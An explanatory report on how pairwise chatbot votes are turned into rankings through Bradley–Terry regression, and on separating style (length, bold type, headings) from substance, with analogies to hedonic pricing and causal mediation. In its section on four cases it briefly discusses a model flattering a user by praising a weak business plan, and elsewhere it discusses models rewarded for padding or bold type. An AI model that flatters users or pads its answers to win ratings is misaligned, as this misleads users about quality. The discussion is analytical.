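# Separating style from substance in human preference data

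## Pairwise votes, the Bradley–Terry model and hedonic regression

When people choose between two answers from AI systems, they respond to both the content and its presentation, including length, headings, bold type and tone. Separating style from substance means estimating how much of the preference is associated with each. A *style attribute* is any measurable feature of how an answer is presented. *Substance* is what makes an answer useful apart from presentation, mainly whether it is correct, complete and relevant. To separate the two, analysts usually apply regression to public rankings of language models (the systems behind chatbots) and to the preference data that companies use for training. Economists use a similar method, hedonic regression, to divide a product's price among its attributes.

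Suppose someone asks whether a price that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent is back where it started. One model replies in a single line that it is not, because 100 becomes 120 and then 96. Another model writes a heading, a friendly opening, several steps with the key words in bold, and a small table, but concludes that the price has not changed because it takes 20 percent of the original 100 instead of 120. A rater who checks the arithmetic will choose the short answer, but one who skims may well choose the long one, and that vote is recorded in the same way as a vote for a better answer.

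Raters do sometimes behave this way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors fared better than those that were merely too short or ungrammatical. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the same difficulty for whole models. They imagine a terse model that is strong on code and facts, and a weaker one that writes long, flowery, nicely formatted responses. A leaderboard with one score per model has to rank one above the other.

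### How the votes come about and where they go

A *pairwise preference* records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose, or that the rater declared a tie. The best-known public collection comes from Arena, a website launched by Berkeley researchers in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later known as LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models reply side by side. The visitor then votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps talking to both until one seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd to grade by the same standard.

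By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. By October 2025 it had more than 4.2 million votes, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). Most votes pick a winner, but many don't. In the English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025 analysed in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), the left answer won 34% of the time and the right answer 35%, with 17% ties and 15% "both bad". Other arenas work in much the same way, including the French government's Compar:IA, which supplied the 137,293 decisive French-language votes used in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026).

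Blind voting takes away the influence of brand names. It does nothing about length or layout, which are in plain view.

The votes matter because of their two main uses, ranking models and training them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses Arena's leaderboard and that the company behind it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026. For training, developers fit a *reward model*, which learns from recorded preferences to score answers, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. If raters prefer bold type, this training can make the language model use it more often. LMArena told its voters that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained".

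Caoui found that between the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, the average response on the site doubled in length, bold passages rose from about 6 per response to 18, and bullet points rose from 5 to between 14 and 15. Length and formatting are therefore no longer a minor part of what raters see. The increase doesn't show that votes caused the change, since the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways.

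### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning votes into a ranking takes a rule that connects the strength of two competitors to the chance that one beats the other. Arena uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give model A a strength *a* and model B a strength *b*. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The natural logarithm of A's odds against B (the log-odds) is *a* − *b*, the difference between their strengths. The *Bradley–Terry model* is therefore a logistic model.

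Analysts fit the Bradley–Terry model as an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is a row in a table with one column per language model. The model on the left gets +1 in its column, the model on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With only two models, the calculation can be done by hand. If A wins 60 votes out of 100, the estimated difference in strength, *a* − *b*, is ln(60/40), or about 0.405.

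With many models, the fit also predicts results for pairs that have seldom or never met. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C at 9 to 4, a win rate of 69%. Real raters can violate this assumption, for example if C is good at exactly the things A does badly. Chiang and colleagues point out that the estimates still behave predictably in large samples when the assumed form is wrong, as long as the analyst computes their uncertainty in a suitably robust way. The strengths are then a best-fitting summary of the win rates, even if no single scale of ability exists. Chiang and colleagues also reweight the votes so that pairs the site showed more often do not dominate the result.

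Only differences enter the formula. Add 5 to every strength and each predicted probability stays the same, so the zero point is arbitrary and the analyst has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set the strength of one model to zero. Zilinskas and colleagues shift all the strengths so that they sum to zero, and then convert them to a more familiar scale:

rating = 1000 + 400 × strength / ln 10

The multiplier 400/ln 10 is about 173.7, and this report calls the resulting units *rating points*. A's lead of 0.405 becomes 70 points. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead to a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one. Neighbours on a leaderboard can easily be ten points apart, which corresponds to a 51.4% chance. The scale follows the Elo system for chess players, and Arena's scores used to be called Elo ratings. Chiang and colleagues moved to Bradley–Terry because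 it suits statistical estimation better. The 1000 is only a reference point, so identical ratings on two different arenas are not comparable.

The way ties are counted also affects ratings more than one might expect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, a 2026 analysis of Arena votes, is one of several works that count a tie as half a win for each side, whereas Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties. If A wins 50 of 100 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties, A leads by 70 rating points under the half-win rule and by 89 when ties are dropped.

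The rows of +1 and −1 contain no information about the answers themselves. The worked examples in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public version of the ranking code, apply the same calculation to professional basketball seasons and video-game tournaments. A model's strength therefore includes the effect of everything that wins it votes, including both correct arithmetic and bold type. Arena says it uses Bradley–Terry partly because the method extends easily to additional features, and its "style control" adds differences in style attributes to the regression. In this regression, a *model coefficient* is a language model's strength after the style terms are included, and a *style coefficient* is the change in the log-odds of winning associated with a one-unit difference in a style attribute. A *style-adjusted ranking* orders models by their model coefficients.

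### Hedonic regression

Economists faced a similar problem with cars and houses long before chatbot preference data existed. One car may cost more than another because it has a bigger engine, a better finish, or both, but the price alone does not show how much each contributes. Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that consumers value the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, so a good is best thought of as a bundle of characteristics. *Hedonic regression* applies this idea by modelling a product's price as a function of its attributes, which gives each attribute an *implicit price*.

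A small equation for houses, with invented numbers, shows the mechanics:

price = 50,000 + 2,500 × floor area in square metres + 12,000 if there is a garden

A 100-square-metre house with a garden comes to 312,000, and an 80-square-metre house without one comes to 250,000. Floor area accounts for 50,000 of the difference and the garden for the other 12,000. No one in this market bought a garden by itself, so the 12,000 comes from comparing many sales of houses that differ in several ways at once.

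Now suppose two builders put up all the houses, and the analyst gives each builder a separate starting value, 50,000 for one and 70,000 for the other. Houses from the second builder sell for 20,000 more than houses from the first with the same floor area and garden. The regression measures this premium but doesn't identify its cause, which might be better insulation, reputation, or a habit of buying plots near good schools.

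Palmquist (1989), in *Land as a Differentiated Factor of Production*, traces hedonic regression to work by Court in 1939 and notes that economists applied it widely from the 1960s on, although Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, provided the first theoretical model to support it. Rosen considered a competitive market in which every product is a list of measured characteristics and every list has a market price. Buyers look for the product at which the price of a little more of each characteristic equals what the addition is worth to them. Sellers choose designs at which that price equals the cost of making the addition. When all buyers and sellers find a match, the slope of the price function along one characteristic is that characteristic's implicit price.

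Nothing requires that slope to be constant, and the house equation is in this respect too simple. Rosen's reason is that buyers cannot untie the bundles: two six-foot cars do not add up to a twelve-foot car, because nobody can drive both at once. In clothing, *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion* (2024) gives an example in which a floral print raises the predicted price of one dress and lowers that of another. (Answers are bundles of this kind as well. A user can't take the arithmetic from one and the table from the other.)

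Price indices are a major use of hedonic regression. If last year's typical laptop cost 1,000 and had 8 gigabytes of memory, and this year's costs 1,050 and has 16, the price seems to have risen by 5%. But if the implicit price of the extra memory is 80, the comparable figure for this year is 970, and laptops have become 3% cheaper. Following individual products from year to year would avoid this calculation, but it fails where shops replace their stock so quickly that few products survive to be compared. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) traces work on hedonic methods for official price statistics back to at least Zvi Griliches in 1961.

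### The correspondence, term by term

A style-adjusted ranking uses the same kind of subtraction. If model A leads model B by 70 rating points, and A's answers tend to be longer by an amount that raters reward with about 68 points, adjusting for length reduces the lead to about 2 points. The parts of the two methods correspond as follows:

| Hedonic regression | Regression on votes with style terms |
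|---|---|
| Product, such as one house | Answer to a prompt |
| Price | Vote between two answers |
| Attribute, such as floor area | Style attribute, such as length |
| Implicit price of the attribute | Style coefficient |
| Product-specific intercept, such as the builder's starting value | Model coefficient |
| Quality-adjusted price index | Style-adjusted ranking |

The most important row is the intercept, where a model's coefficient corresponds to the builder's 20,000. The coefficient is what remains after accounting for the listed attributes. Calling it "substance" is an interpretation that goes beyond the regression, because it could reflect correctness or a style attribute that nobody measured. The remainder in a price index is easier to interpret because it is the change in what people pay for an equivalent bundle.

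The style adjustment resembles hedonic regression, but nothing in the documents shows that one came from the other. Li and colleagues, who introduced the adjustment at Arena, call it "a standard technique in statistics" and cite length-controlled AlpacaEval, an earlier correction for length in a benchmark judged by a language model. They do not mention hedonic pricing. Zilinskas and colleagues give the same account of the method's origins.

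*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) builds explicitly on Lancaster and Rosen to put a money value on the style of AI-generated text. In its experiment, 117 participants rated the output of four anonymous models and then bid between $0 and $15 for access to the one they preferred. Karim regressed the bids on an aesthetic index (prose quality and originality) and a functional index (clarity, tone and conciseness). Bids were $0.52 higher for each additional unit on the aesthetic index, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that style has no value, because the bids never led to purchases. A single underlying factor accounted for 63% of the variation in the ratings, and clarity and prose quality loaded on it almost equally. People who find an answer clear also tend to find it well written, so asking raters to score style and substance separately may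 not separate them.

### Where the parallel breaks

A house sale records a price, but a vote records only which of two outcomes occurred, so the size of a preference can be inferred only from how often raters agree. To express improvements in language models in dollars, Caoui had to use an outside survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from such models in 2024.

Votes have no prices to set the scale, so strengths and style coefficients are measured relative to the randomness in people's choices. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of votes by attentive raters, a lead of 191 rating points. If half the voters then start clicking at random, A wins 62.5% of votes and its lead shrinks to 89 points, though neither model has changed. Style coefficients shrink in the same way, so a smaller length coefficient on one arena than on another is not by itself evidence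 that its users care less about length.

Rosen's implicit prices also reflect supply and demand together. The price function touches the valuations of many different buyers and the costs of many different sellers, and Rosen wrote that such an envelope "by itself reveals nothing about the underlying members that generate it". It shows demand alone only when all buyers are identical. A style coefficient does not reflect production costs. Bold type, for example, costs a developer almost nothing to produce. In Rosen's competitive market, a characteristic that costs nothing to add should command no premium at the margin, however much buyers like it, because any seller can supply it. Raters who like bold type, however, will still vote for it. Developers still influence the data by deciding which combinations of style and substance raters see.

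Another difference is that Rosen assumes all buyers perceive the same amount of each characteristic in a given product, even if they value it differently. That is reasonable for floor area and for the length of an answer, but not for correctness. The rater who chose the long answer about the 20 percent rise may care a great deal about arithmetic and not have noticed the mistake. A small estimated reward for accuracy could mean that raters don't care about errors or that they don't notice them, and votes alone can't distinguish the two.

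For these reasons, the vote regression is closer to methods that start from choices. In *conjoint analysis*, which market researchers use, respondents choose among product descriptions whose attributes the researcher has deliberately varied. Arena votes resemble these choices, but the site pairs models at random and does not control the attributes of what they write.

*Discrete-choice models* are closer still. They assume that each option's utility has a systematic part and a random part, and that people choose the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow the type-I extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(V − U)), where U and V are the systematic utilities of A and B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities in place of strengths. A Bradley–Terry regression with style terms is therefore a discrete-choice model,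 and economists who study language models have treated it as one. Caoui estimates demand for language models from Arena votes, as do Fradkin and colleagues, using the methods economists apply to differentiated products.

The estimates from Fradkin and colleagues can be applied to the opening example. Their model covers 115,396 votes and includes thirteen features of each response, a separate effect for each of 105 language models, and an accuracy score from 0 to 10 assigned by another language model. For a user with average tastes, one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.39 to the log-odds of winning, a table adds 0.16, and one standard deviation of extra bold type adds 0.06. Suppose the long answer has all three advantages, 0.61 in total, and both answers come from equally liked models. If the long answer's mistake lowers its accuracy score to 3, against 10 for the one-line answer,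 that subtracts 1.3 from its log-odds, and the one-line answer wins about two times in three. If the mistake is scored less harshly, at 7, it subtracts only 0.29, and the long answer wins 58% of the time.

Those figures are averages, and many users' preferences differ from them. The same estimates imply that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table, and that 9% prefer the shorter of two answers. The coefficient for tables is positive but small because nearly as many users dislike tables as like them, and their opposing preferences mostly cancel out.

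## Deciding what a style-adjusted score should mean

Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way, states that a gap between style-adjusted ratings converts into an expected win rate only for answers that are alike in style. Real answers differ in style, so the adjusted lead is a poor forecast of how often users will prefer one model to the other, and it doesn't measure correctness either.

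Statisticians call the quantity that a score is meant to estimate its *estimand*. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, warns against treating a ranking under one estimand as a ranking under another. On one benchmark of AI agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with labels from human experts, while GPT-4o ranked first with labels from a small language model. Removing style also requires choosing an estimand, because "remove style" can refer to several.

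### Three quantities

Let models A and B answer the same prompt, and let Y equal 1 if the rater picks A's answer and 0 if the rater picks B's, ignoring ties for now.

*Total appeal* is the probability that Y = 1 when each model answers in its own way. The raw ranking estimates it.

*Appeal at equal style* is the probability that Y = 1 when A and B supply the answers but both answers have the same style *s*. Call it D(*s*). It corresponds to a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of one cause on an outcome with a mediator held at a fixed value. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives the general formula:

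CDE(m) = E[Y₁ₘ] − E[Y₀ₘ]

The controlled direct effect is the average outcome with the cause present minus the average with it absent, holding the mediator at level m in both cases. Against a fixed opponent B, the cause is present when A wrote the answer and absent when B did. B should win half its votes against itself at equal style, so the controlled direct effect is D(*s*) − ½.

*Substance alone* is Q_A − Q_B, the difference between the two models in correctness, completeness and relevance. It doesn't depend on votes, so a grader with an answer key could measure part of it.

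An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the log-odds that A wins are 0.5 for each unit by which A leads in substance, plus 0.4 for each unit by which A's answer is longer, and that A leads by one unit on both. The total is 0.9, so A wins 71% of votes and leads by 156 rating points. If the answers were equally long, the log-odds would be 0.5, and A would win 62% of votes and lead by 87 points. If the raters then became careless and noticed only half as much of the difference in substance, the equal-length lead would fall to 43 points, even though A would still lead by one unit in substance.

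### The paths from model to vote

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here one path runs from the model to style to the vote, because some models use a lot of bold type and raters respond to it. Another path runs from the model to substance to the vote. If those were the only arrows, the analyst could remove the style path without affecting the substance path.

But substance also affects length, because a fuller answer usually needs more words. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended examination questions. Other runs of the same models then graded the answers against the official scoring standards. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin found no reward for length itself. The longer answers covered more of what the question asked for,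 and the link between length and score disappeared in comparisons across writers.

In the invented example, suppose half of A's extra length consists of steps that its better substance requires, and the other half is habit. Length adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so 0.2 of that is an effect of substance. An equal-length ranking removes all 0.4. A score that credited A with every effect of its better substance would add this 0.2 to the 0.5 that substance contributes directly. The total is 0.7, or 122 points, which neither the raw ranking nor the adjusted one reports.

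### Confounder or mediator

Li and colleagues treat length and formatting as confounders, and acknowledge that the definition "is to some extent up to our interpretation". *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes features such as length as "undesirable mediators". The two groups run similar regressions, but "confounder" and "mediator" imply different things about the result.

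A confounder is a common cause of the attribute under study and the vote, while a mediator is something through which the attribute affects the vote. When an arena pairs models at random, answer length cannot confound the effect of the *model* on the vote, because the site picks the models before either has written a word. Length is a mediator, since it transmits part of the model's effect. Adjusting for a confounder removes an error from an estimate, but adjusting for a mediator changes what is being estimated. Random pairing already prevents confounding in the comparison of total appeal, so an analyst who wants to measure total appeal should not adjust for length.

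Ordinary confounding does occur when users choose which models compete. About 19% of the decisive votes on Compar:IA came from pairs the user had selected. Someone who enjoys long answers may well select models known for them, and the user's taste is then a common cause of the pairing and the vote. But when Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the random pairs, their estimates for bold type hardly changed.

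Substance confounds the effect of *length* on the vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If the regression contains no measure of quality, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality, and the adjustment then subtracts too much from the scores of models whose answers are long because they are good. The user can also be a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get detailed answers full of jargon, and also happen to like such answers.

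*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* lists four kinds of confounding. An equal-style comparison, which estimates a controlled direct effect, must address two of them: common causes of the exposure and the outcome (here, model and vote), and common causes of the mediator and the outcome (style and vote). Random pairing takes care of the first, but addressing the second requires measuring substance.

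*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, estimates such a split. In one task, the treatment lowered the quality scores of participants' documents by 4.96 points, of which 1.61 ran through word count and 3.34 did not. The calculation assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both word count and quality, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. It would fail if, for example, some participants ran out of ideas and therefore wrote less and scored lower. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has the same problem in human comparisons of outputs whose quality the researchers deliberately varied. Length could account for about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better output, but better outputs were also longer, so the paper does not call that share a bias.

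It is less obvious whether a score should be adjusted for loading time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) treats loading time as a confounder, alongside length and formatting, in a ranking meant to reflect "core model capabilities". Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it replies, from second place to seventh. But the delay comes partly from that reasoning, and the thinking versions of Claude beat their ordinary versions on harder prompts, so some of what the control removed may have been capability.

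### Does style belong to helpfulness?

An analyst who could measure every path would still have to decide which ones should count. People who regard style as a bias can point to evidence that length sways readers without informing them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Dubois and colleagues argue from incentives that a feature that predicts preference today may stop predicting it once developers start to optimise for it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with participants' ratings of any feature, although the survey of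 their priorities had never mentioned it. This may be weaker support for treating length as a bias than it looks, because the survey gave participants no chance to say that they like long answers.

The opposing view is that readable presentation is part of helpfulness, since people get little use from an answer they can't follow. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and others, covering 103 studies and 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people retain and apply what they learned from teaching materials. Length also mattered in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), where people shown wrong output from a language model reached the right answer markedly more often if the output was of medium length than if it was short or long. These findings are good evidence that presentation affects what readers get out of an answer, but poor evidence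 that raters vote for the presentation that helps them, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer will sometimes reject the more useful one.

A third position is that raters use style to guess at quality they haven't checked, rather than valuing it for itself. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and had 300 participants uncover it with the mouse as they read. The participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. Someone who has read half an answer has to guess about the rest, and a tidy layout may be a reasonable basis for the guess. Scale AI found that users favoured answers that loaded more slowly, and similarly suggests that they may take the wait as a sign of thoroughness.

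If this is right, style should matter less when raters have more information. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% higher odds after several turns. But users choose whether to continue, so the two sets of votes may differ in other ways.

A signal also has to remain informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models made tailored writing easy to produce, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Headings and bold type are just as easy to produce, so there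 is reason to expect them to become less informative too. On the signal view, whether to remove style depends on how well it still tracks substance among current models, which can change from year to year.

### Four cases

Padding is the best case for the bias position. If an answer states its conclusion three times, an editor can delete two of those statements without changing any claim. The other two positions don't justify rewarding padding either, because it wastes the reader's time and misleadingly suggests effort.

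Worked reasoning in a mathematics answer is much harder to classify as style or substance. Writing out the steps can change the model's result, and it lets the reader check it. Shortening the answer to match a one-line reply would remove the proof. But participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* often trusted step-by-step reasoning even when its conclusion was wrong. A word count doesn't distinguish steps that prove something from steps that only resemble a proof, so adjusting for length is too harsh on the first kind and may be about right for the second.

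Suppose next that the user asks for a summary in three bullet points, and one model supplies them while the other writes a paragraph. The user asked for the formatting, but a regression with a term for lists will count part of the second model's failure as a difference in style. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the value of formatting varies with the task. Across all votes, code blocks had almost no association with winning (+0.8% in the odds per standard deviation). The figure was +13.1% in coding tasks and −6.1% in writing tasks, though the tasks were sorted by a rough keyword rule. Tone can also be part of a request. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and suggested that prompts such as "Roast me" explain this.

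Flattery is partly a matter of tone, and in the same data very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when a model calls a weak business plan brilliant, most of the fault lies in the substance. The same reply in a flat voice would still say that the plan is good, so equalising tone would not fix it. An honest reply matched to the flattering one in tone would, oddly, have to deliver the bad news with great enthusiasm.

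### Equal at what length?

These cases suggest that, as a rule of thumb, "the same answer at equal length" makes sense if an editor could make the change without altering what the answer claims. Removing bold type and cutting padding both pass this test. Shortening a proof usually fails it, and so does stretching a complete one-line reply to 300 words, because the extra words must be either filler or new content.

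Works on mediation disagree about whether such comparisons correspond to anything real. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists as an advantage of controlled direct effects that an experiment could in principle test them. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, say that real interventions cannot generally reproduce a direct effect, though it is still useful to someone who wants to avoid certain pathways. With chatbot answers, an experiment could in principle test such a comparison for headings, but generally not for length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, so the data contain few examples of the combination the counterfactual describes.

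The analyst also has to choose the level at which to hold style equal. The usual regression avoids this choice by assuming that A's lead is the same at every length, which may be false. If A explains well when it has room and B is good at one-line replies, A might win 45% of votes when both replies are 50 words long and 65% when both are 500. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out, a controlled direct effect then takes a different value at each level of the mediator, which here is length, so there is no single style-free lead.

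Dubois and colleagues use the length of a baseline model's answer to each prompt as the reference length. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had an average output length of 2,049, compared with 1,069 for Claude 2. Claude 2's adjusted score therefore estimates how it would perform if its answers were nearly twice as long. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to compare the models at equal length is a simplifying assumption.

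It makes sense to let the reference vary by prompt, since a question about a date and a request for an essay call for different lengths. This brings the quantity closer to a *natural direct effect*, which sets the mediator to the value it would have taken under one of the two conditions. *Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators* gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, where it is more realistic to assume each smoker has the other illnesses they would have had as a non-smoker than to assume everyone has the same illnesses. However, substance affects length as well as preference. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025), when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the data cannot identify natural effects without further assumptions, even if the analyst has measured that common cause. An *interventional* effect avoids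 this problem by drawing the mediator from a stated distribution. For a general leaderboard, that could be the range of lengths that current models typically produce for that kind of prompt, which is probably the most defensible reference available.

### Matching the quantity to the decision

A buyer gets a model's style along with its substance, so the unadjusted score is the natural one for choosing a product, provided that the voters resemble the product's users, since people differ in how long they want responses to be. The style-adjusted score is more useful to a buyer who plans to set the format through instructions. For tracking capability, the style-adjusted score is only a proxy, because it still includes the effects of unmeasured style and misses errors that raters overlook.

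Training a reward model needs a different comparison, in which substance stays fixed and style varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a good target for mathematics questions, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. It rejects "global length neutrality" as a goal. Some recent reward models already overcorrect and penalise longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

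| Decision | Quantity to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Total appeal among similar users and prompts; appeal at equal style if the buyer will fix the format | Raters may like answers that mislead them |
| Tracking capability | Substance alone, from tests or expert grading; appeal at equal style as a stand-in | Adjusting for length can remove real quality |
| Training a reward model | Effect of style at fixed substance, which should be zero unless the prompt calls for that style | Blanket neutrality penalises answers that need the length |

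## Choosing and measuring the style attributes

A style adjustment accounts only for the attributes the analyst lists, and if the count of headings is wrong, the adjustment removes the wrong amount of their effect. Li and colleagues began Arena's style control with four attributes: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages in markdown (the plain-text marks, such as asterisks around a word, that a chat interface turns into formatting). Two years later, *RSI Arena* used the same four. Other work adds emoji, tone, citations, readability and vocabulary variety.

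### Counting rules

Length has no natural unit, although it looks like the easiest attribute to measure. Analysts usually count tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the counts for two answers are comparable only if both were made with the same tokeniser, the program that splits the text. *RSI Arena* runs one of OpenAI's tokenisers over every answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) counts characters instead.

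Zilinskas and colleagues measure formatting by searching the text for patterns. A heading is a line that starts with one to six hash signs and a space, and a bold passage is text between double asterisks. The choice of unit also affects these counts. A list of twelve items adds 12 to a count of list items but 1 to a count of lists, and a whole paragraph in bold counts the same as a single bold word. Scale AI parses the markdown and counts all its elements together, so a heading and a bold word have the same weight.

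Code can distort these counts. A Python comment starts with a hash sign, usually followed by a space, as a Markdown heading does, so a program with twelve comments can look like an answer with twelve headings. An adjustment based on that count would treat well-commented code as heavy formatting. *RSI Arena* avoids this by removing code blocks before it counts anything else.

The count should also cover only what the rater had seen before voting. In 11.2% of the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the conversation continued after the vote, so they removed the later turns. Many reasoning models also write a long chain of working that the interface hides. If the count includes it, a one-line answer may register as 2,000 tokens. Zilinskas and colleagues ignored reasoning that the dataset stored separately and deleted any that appeared between tags in the answer, though they acknowledged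 that untagged reasoning could still be counted.

When a conversation has several turns, the analyst has to decide whether to count every turn or only the last. Suppose model A writes 600 tokens and then 200, while model B writes 200 and then 300. A is longer over both turns, by 800 tokens to 500, but B is longer in the last turn. *RSI Arena* counts every turn, which suits a site where the two conversations run separately from the start. The question hardly arises on Scale AI's platform, because raters compare two replies to the same message after a shared conversation.

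Readability formulas combine similar counts. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, for example, rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. Calculating them requires detecting where sentences end, so a bulleted list without full stops may count as one very long sentence. Zilinskas and colleagues tried three formulas, including one calibrated for French, and found that readability added little once the regression included length.

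The definition of a style attribute can matter a lot, as it does for vocabulary variety. The simplest measure, the *type-token ratio*, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as an answer gets longer because words like "the" and "of" repeat. A *moving-average* version computes the ratio within every stretch of 50 words and averages the results, which removes most of the dependence on length. When Zilinskas and colleagues put both measures in one regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in the simple ratio was associated with 26% lower odds of winning, while the same increase in the moving average, also measured in standard deviations, was associated with 17% higher odds. Someone who looked only at the simple ratio might have concluded that raters dislike a varied vocabulary.

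### Expressing the difference between two answers

The regression takes one number per attribute for each vote. The two answers' counts can be combined into that number in several ways, and the table applies four of them to pairs of answer lengths. The last column divides the difference in length by its standard deviation across all votes (here an invented 500 tokens) and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

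| Lengths in tokens | Raw difference | Difference divided by sum | Log ratio | Standardised difference through tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 4,000 and 500 | 3,500 | 0.78 | 2.08 | 1.00 |

Using the raw difference assumes no diminishing returns, so a hundred extra tokens add the same amount to the log-odds whether the other answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. Scale AI uses it and reports that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Zilinskas and colleagues also use raw differences, but their results suggest that the assumption is wrong. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

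Li and colleagues divide the difference by the sum, on the ground that 500 and 520 tokens are roughly the same length while 20 and 40 are very different. The result depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, as does the log ratio, and both therefore assume that an extra token is worth less in a longer answer. They differ at the extremes. Each doubling adds another 0.69 to the log ratio without limit, whereas the difference divided by the sum can never exceed 1. (It equals the tanh of half the log ratio, so for answers of similar length the two are interchangeable.)

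The tanh version, which Li and colleagues attribute to length-controlled AlpacaEval, has diminishing returns of another kind. Twenty extra tokens count the same whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500, but once the gap is large, widening it further has almost no effect on the measure.

Measuring length differences as ratios may not be quite right either. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, using normalised differences. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups. Answers to those lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. Doubling a short answer adds fewer words than doubling a long one, and raters appear to reward it less. Factual questions may also call for shorter answers. Either way, using a single length coefficient for all prompts corrects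 too much for length on factual lookups.

For formatting, dividing the difference between two counts by their sum gives a variable that is most sensitive to whether only one of the answers uses the feature. One bold phrase against none scores 1, and so does forty against none, while forty against thirty-nine scores about 0.01. When neither answer has any bold phrases, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which *RSI Arena* sets to 0. A log ratio doesn't work with zeros unless the analyst adds a constant, usually 1, to every count.

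Unusual answers also affect the scale. When Zilinskas and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end, their estimate for bold type rose from 19.0% to 22.3% higher odds per standard deviation.

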